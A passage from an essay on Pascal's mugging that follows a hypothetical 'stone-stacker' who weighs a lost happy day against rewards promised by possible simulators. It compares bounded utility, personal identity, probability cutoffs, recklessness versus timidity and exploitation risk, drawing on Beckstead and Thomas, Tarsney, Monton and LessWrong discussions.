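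This works for someone who wants to improve the world. But a stone-stacker who cares only about their own happy days has one day at stake in base reality and the whole promised life at stake in a simulation where the promise is kept. Weighting by stakes then gives the same calculation that favoured stacking.

Matolcsi accepts that simulated people might earn rewards in the simulators' universe, and that these rewards could matter more than anything at stake in a small base reality. But he argues that the choices of that larger universe's inhabitants matter even more. An altruist may therefore want to act as if they were one of those inhabitants, but someone trying to maximize their own years of life has no reason to.

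Matolcsi says he has no really good answer for selfish people and suspects that the naive idea of selfishness is incoherent. His best guess is that they should help humanity keep control of its future, bargain for a share of the wealth, and perhaps spend some of it on happy simulations of their earlier selves, which would be another way to get a long simulated life.

### Other uses of the day

In a LessWrong discussion of charities that try to prevent human extinction, a commenter pointed out that a mugger makes two claims. The first is that vast payoffs are possible. No realistic amount of evidence could make this improbable enough to offset the size of the payoff. The second is that paying the mugger is more likely to produce such a payoff than any other use of the money. Ordinary evidence easily refutes the second claim, so the commenter thought even someone who wants to maximise total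 happiness should refuse to pay.

The stone-stacker can make the same comparison. Suppose a day spent on Matolcsi's plan has a one in a billion chance of leading to a life as long as the one stacking might bring. Stacking stones for a day unprompted is 100 times less likely to lead to such a life, so, as with a reward for refusing, no promise could make it the better choice. A stranger's message would raise the chance for stacking to one in 10 million, making it better than the plan.

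Another contributor to the discussion noted that someone who gives everything to the first mugger has nothing left for a second one who proves his powers with huge glowing text. If the stone-stacker had only one day to spare, spending it unprompted would give a one in 100 billion chance of reward. Waiting for a stranger to ask would give a one in a billion chance, using the earlier figures (10⁻⁴ that such simulators exist, 10⁻⁴ that they would send a stranger, and 0.1 that they would deliver the reward). The stone-stacker would also have a 99% chance of keeping the happy day because no stranger came.

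For an altruist, the alternatives can be worth far more than one happy day. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a descendant of Pascal meets a mugger in a pub. The mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague, and that the brewery behind the local ale also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine. The mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint because the laboratory needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the brewery story one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves an expected ten lives.

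Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway, which cuts the figure to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days per life, that is still 2,000 days, though the mugger miscalculates it as 200. If a day spent helping people were worth as much as the pint, the promise an altruistic stone-stacker would need to break even would rise from 270 million years to about 550 billion.

However, this reasoning does not give anyone their happy day back. Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that every action carries some risk to humanity. Driving to one shop takes Pascal past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the same shop's calming blue packaging might make some future leader less rash. The mugger answers, as Yudkowsky did, that such chances are unlikely to cancel exactly.

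### How much is a very long life worth?

So far, the break-even promise has been calculated as if every promised day were worth as much as the day given up. In the eighteenth century, the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected prize, led mathematicians to question the equivalent assumption about money. According to *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that 20 million coins would please a sensible person no more than 10 million. He also tried a gentler rule, in which value grows with the square root of the money, and Daniel Bernoulli later proposed that it grows with the logarithm.

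These rules can be applied to days of life. Suppose a stone-stacker has 50 years, or 18,250 happy days, left to live. If the chance of reward is one in 100 billion, Cramér's square root raises the break-even promise from 270 million years to about 375 trillion. Bernoulli's logarithm raises it to a number of days with about 2.4 million digits. Both promises are finite, so simulators with enough computing power could still make a good enough offer.

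Only an upper limit on value can make every promise too small. One simple formula with a limit of B ordinary happy days is:

value of N promised days = B × N / (N + B)

A short promise is then worth almost its full length, while no promise is ever worth as much as B. If p is the chance of reward and the act costs one day, the break-even promise is:

N = B / (pB − 1)

No promise is long enough to make the offer worth taking if pB is one or less, that is, if the limit B is no higher than the original break-even promise.

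| Chance of reward | No limit | Limit of a million days | Limit of 100 million days | Limit of a trillion days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ (no message) | 270 million years | no promise is enough | no promise is enough | 300 million years |
| 10⁻⁷ (a stranger's word) | 27,000 years | no promise is enough | 30,000 years | 27,000 years |
| 10⁻³ (a window one person sees) | just under 3 years | just under 3 years | just under 3 years | just under 3 years |

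A million days is about 2,700 years. A person with that limit can therefore ignore the stranger without ignoring the window.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that the value of extra happy years has a limit, though they cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for a classic defence of the idea. They imagine someone for whom the value of 10 billion extra years is extremely close to the limit. This person chooses between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Since the additional years add almost no value, the person may choose the first bet to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

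That is hard to accept. A limit on the value of other people's lives is even harder to accept, because helping the poor would then matter less if many good things had happened in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas also raise this objection, but it has less force against someone valuing their own years, because the value of another year can reasonably depend on how many years a person has already had.

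Time in a simulation might also be a special case. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* mentions days in heaven as a reward that need not become less valuable as it accumulates, and simulators could presumably make each day as good as the last. A limit also only partly protects a person who is unsure whether there is one. Suppose the stone-stacker thinks there is a 99% chance that the limit is a million days and a 1% chance that there is none. If they average over the two views, the break-even promise is about 27 billion years, and almost all of its expected value comes from the view with no limit.

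### Would they be the same person's years?

A selfish stone-stacker also needs to be the one who enjoys the reward. The offer makes this easier in one respect, because the reward arrives only if the stone-stacker is already simulated, so a simulated afterlife would be the same kind of existence as their present one. Someone who doubts that a computer program could ever be them must also doubt that they are simulated now.

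It is less clear what has to carry over from one simulation to the next. Matolcsi follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that survival matters because of psychological connections such as memory and character. If simulators split Matolcsi into many branches for a few hours and kept only one, he would regard the surviving branch as basically him. He thinks ending is no worse for the other branches than forgetting a drunken party the next morning.

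Suppose simulators split the stone-stacker into 1,000 branches on the day of the act, and only one branch survives to receive the reward. On Matolcsi's view, all 1,000 have a successor who enjoys it, so the break-even promise stays at 270 million years. If each branch is instead a separate person, each has only a one in 1,000 chance of receiving the reward, and the break-even promise rises to 270 billion years.

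Psychological connections also weaken with time. Someone who has lived for a million years may remember nothing of the day with the stones and share none of the stone-stacker's tastes. If the stone-stacker therefore cares 0.1% less about each successive year, even an endless reward is worth only about 1,000 years. A one in 100 billion chance of it is worth a third of a second, and a one in 10 million chance is worth 53 minutes. Even at the higher chance, spending a whole day on a stranger's word would be justified only if the stone-stacker's concern faded by less than about one part in 27,000 a year.

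So a person can conclude that the value of a long life is limited without claiming that happiness becomes less valuable. Simulators could prevent the fading by keeping the stone-stacker's memories and character fixed, but many of the promised days might then nearly repeat earlier ones. They could prevent boredom by erasing memories, but this would weaken the connections.

Matolcsi goes further and says that no coherent notion of self makes it sensible to found a cult to transfer yourself to a different type of simulation. That seems too strong for the stone-stacker's case. If one simulation continued into the next without branching, the stone-stacker would have much the same reason to care about the first simulated year as about next year.

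### The case for ignoring tiny chances

Another way to refuse is to ignore very small probabilities. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", and that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. Smith also defends ignoring such probabilities in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli.

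The stone-stacker could easily end up as Monton describes. If one unprompted day of stacking is worth giving up a happy day, so is the next. Someone who stacked stones every day for 50 years would give up all 18,250 of their remaining happy days. Even if each day brought a separate one in 100 billion chance of a reward, the chance of ever earning one would be about one in 5.5 million. It would take about 190 million years of daily stacking to reach an even chance.

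A common defense of expected value is that gains and losses average out over many bets. Here they don't average out within any human life, but a defender of long shots could reply that they do across many people. Suppose a god decides for ten trillion people on separate worlds, each with an independent one in 100 billion chance of reward. If everyone stacks stones, about 100 people will be rewarded. If the promise is a trillion days each, people will gain about 100 trillion days in total and give up ten trillion, so a god who cared about everyone equally should tell them all to stack. The defender could add that it would be strange if what one person should do depended on whether the other worlds existed.

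The argument has some force for an altruist, but a selfish stone-stacker gets nothing when someone on another world wins. The chances also may not be independent. If all ten trillion people have the same simulators, who either reward stone-stacking or don't, then the gains and losses don't average out for the god either.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

The best argument against ignoring small chances starts with large chances and reduces them slightly at each step. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person holds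 a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

The ticket's chance of working falls below the stone-stacker's one in 100 billion after about 25,300 trades. Anyone who thinks it was foolish to trade a guaranteed year for that ticket has to say which trade was a mistake, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it implies that any chance, however tiny, is better than a sure thing when the finite reward is large enough. They call a theory "timid" if it implies that a slightly lower chance of a reward is sometimes not worth accepting, no matter how much larger the reward is.

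A person who values extra life by the formula above, with a limit of a million days, stops after the seventh trade. They then have a 99.3% chance of ten million years, and they don't think a chance of 100 million years is worth lowering it. Many people might make the same choice.

Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion does much worse. They accept about 20,700 trades before the probability falls below the cutoff. By then they have swapped a guaranteed year for a chance of just over one in a billion, and will almost certainly die that night too. Ignoring tiny chances therefore prevents the kind of outcome that worried Monton only if the cutoff is much higher.

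Ignoring chances below a cutoff also leads to peculiar choices near the cutoff. If the cutoff is one in a billion, a person following this rule must prefer one stranger's offer of a single hour at a probability just above it to another's offer of 10¹⁸ days at a probability just below it. Beckstead and Thomas consider a more careful version of the rule, which sets aside the most extreme good and bad outcomes except to break ties, but it has the same problem.

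The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion in his paper *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), where "fanaticism" means nearly the same willingness to take long shots. Our dislike of that conclusion is suspect partly because nobody can picture such large payoffs. The commenter who compared uses of the mugger's money similarly argued that experience never teaches anyone to feel the difference in value, because saving 1,000 lives does not feel billions of times as rewarding as eating a chocolate bar.

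But Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness has serious problems of its own. In the St. Petersburg game, a reckless person values a turn more than any prize they could win from it, so after winning they would always trade the prize for another turn. Recklessness also brings back the infinite rewards that a finite promise was supposed to avoid. If a one in 100 billion chance of some finite reward is better than a certain happy life, then the same chance of an endless reward is better too. This holds for any smaller chance, so a reckless stone-stacker should prefer even the smallest chance of an endless life to any finite life they could be sure of.

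A person who is more cautious about risk needs a longer promise, but a long enough one can still make the request worth following. On one popular theory, a cautious person shrinks the probability of the better outcomes before calculating. If the stone-stacker squares the one in 100 billion chance, the break-even promise rises to 10²² days, or about 27 billion billion years.

### Where would a cutoff fall?

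*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, an October 2025 post by the LessWrong user MattAlexander, collects possible answers. One comes from Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, which suggests ignoring an event if we should expect it to happen less than once over a lifetime of similar chances. For someone who gets one offer a day for 50 years, the cutoff is one in 18,250. The stranger's offer, at one in 10 million, and unprompted stacking, at one in 100 billion, both fall below it. But Sotala also considers requiring the expected number to be below 0.001, for people who are more averse to risk. That lowers the cutoff to about one in 18 million, so the stranger's offer can no longer be ignored, though unprompted stacking still can.

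People act on chances not much larger than the stranger's. As *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out, we routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seatbelt does not show that large sacrifices make sense at such odds. The numbers support this reply. For someone with 18,250 happy days left, avoiding a one in a million chance of death is worth about 26 minutes, and avoiding a one in 10 million chance is worth less than three minutes. That is more than enough to justify fastening a seatbelt, but not giving up a day.

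The philosopher Christian Tarsney has suggested a probability cutoff of around one in a billion for practical purposes, which would fall between the stone-stacker's two figures. His argument starts from our uncertainty about how much value the world will contain regardless of what we do. One option is clearly better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of total value. Because the totals are so uncertain, a bet with a moderate chance of a large gain can pass this test against a small sure benefit. If the chance is small enough, the bet fails the test, and a person may refuse it even though it has the higher expected value.

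*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* notes that this makes refusing permissible but leaves open whether anyone should refuse. The cutoff also depends on the size of the background uncertainty relative to the sure benefit. Somebody who cares only about their own life might be uncertain about its length by about 20 years, only 7,300 times the day at stake. The uncertainty about the whole world's future is much larger. The cutoff for the selfish stone-stacker should therefore be far higher than one in a billion, and refusing the stranger would be permissible as well.

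Another possible reason for a cutoff is that nobody can estimate tiny probabilities reliably. Yudkowsky has doubted that a person can be 99.99% confident that 53 is a prime number. But an unreliable estimate of one in 100 billion could as easily be too low as too high, and anyone who rounds it to zero assumes it is too high.

A commenter on the post recommends the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's wealth to stake on repeated bets. However large the prize, the recommended share is never larger than the probability of winning. If the stone-stacker's wealth is 18,250 days, the limit is less than three minutes for the stranger's offer and about a sixtieth of a second for unprompted stacking. But the formula assumes that a larger stake earns a larger prize, and the simulators want exactly one day. It also gives poor results for threats. Another participant in the discussion calculated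 that someone following it would give up 90% of their wealth to avoid a one in a trillion chance of losing practically everything.

Any cutoff also has the problem that probabilities depend on how people divide up the possibilities. A disaster with a one in 100 chance of happening this century has only about a one in 5 billion chance of happening in any particular minute, so someone who considered each minute separately could ignore it. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories that ignore improbable possibilities cannot escape this dependence. The same problem applies to the stone-stacker's happy day. It could unfold in trillions of slightly different ways, each less likely than one in 100 billion, and someone following a rule that ignored them all would have no reason to keep the day.

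### A reputation for paying

So far, the stone-stacker has judged each offer separately. But a person who gives up a day for one stranger may get similar requests from others, and *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* lists this as a practical reason not to pay. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* calls an agent that people can exploit this way a "money pump".

The new visitors would be mostly pranksters, because a reputation for agreeing attracts people looking for an easy victim. With the earlier figures, someone who always agrees but has no reputation faces a 1% chance of a prankster, so their expected loss is about a hundredth of a day. The chance of a real envoy whose simulators deliver the reward is one in a billion. Dividing the expected loss by that chance gives a break-even promise of 27,000 years. If a reputation for agreeing brings 1,000 pranksters and no more envoys, the loss rises to 1,000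 days and the break-even promise to 2.7 billion years.

Even that is far below the 2.7 quadrillion years that Bostrom's mugger promised. A person who valued every day equally would think it worthwhile to stack stones for all 1,000 pranksters, even if doing so took up every remaining day. Someone who accepts both an unlimited value for extra life and the expected-value rule therefore cannot use the danger of exploitation as a reason to refuse. The danger matters more to a person who places a high but limited value on extra life. With a limit of 100 million days, the stranger's offer of 30,000 years was worth taking, but a one in a billion chance of a reward worth at most 100 million days is worth far less than the 1,000 days lost.

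A reputation for responding to offers might also attract simulators, because those who want to influence base reality have more reason to simulate people who respond. Real envoys could then become more common along with the pranksters. If both increased a thousandfold, the break-even promise would stay at 27,000 years. But acting on the reputation is easier for pranksters, who only need to hear about the stone-stacker from a neighbour or a video, than for simulators, who would have to build a world.

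A request for a wallet invites more exploitation than a request for stone stacks, because a thief can spend the money. Someone who quietly stacks stones on their own initiative gives strangers nothing to exploit, but has only the one in 100 billion chance to justify losing a day.
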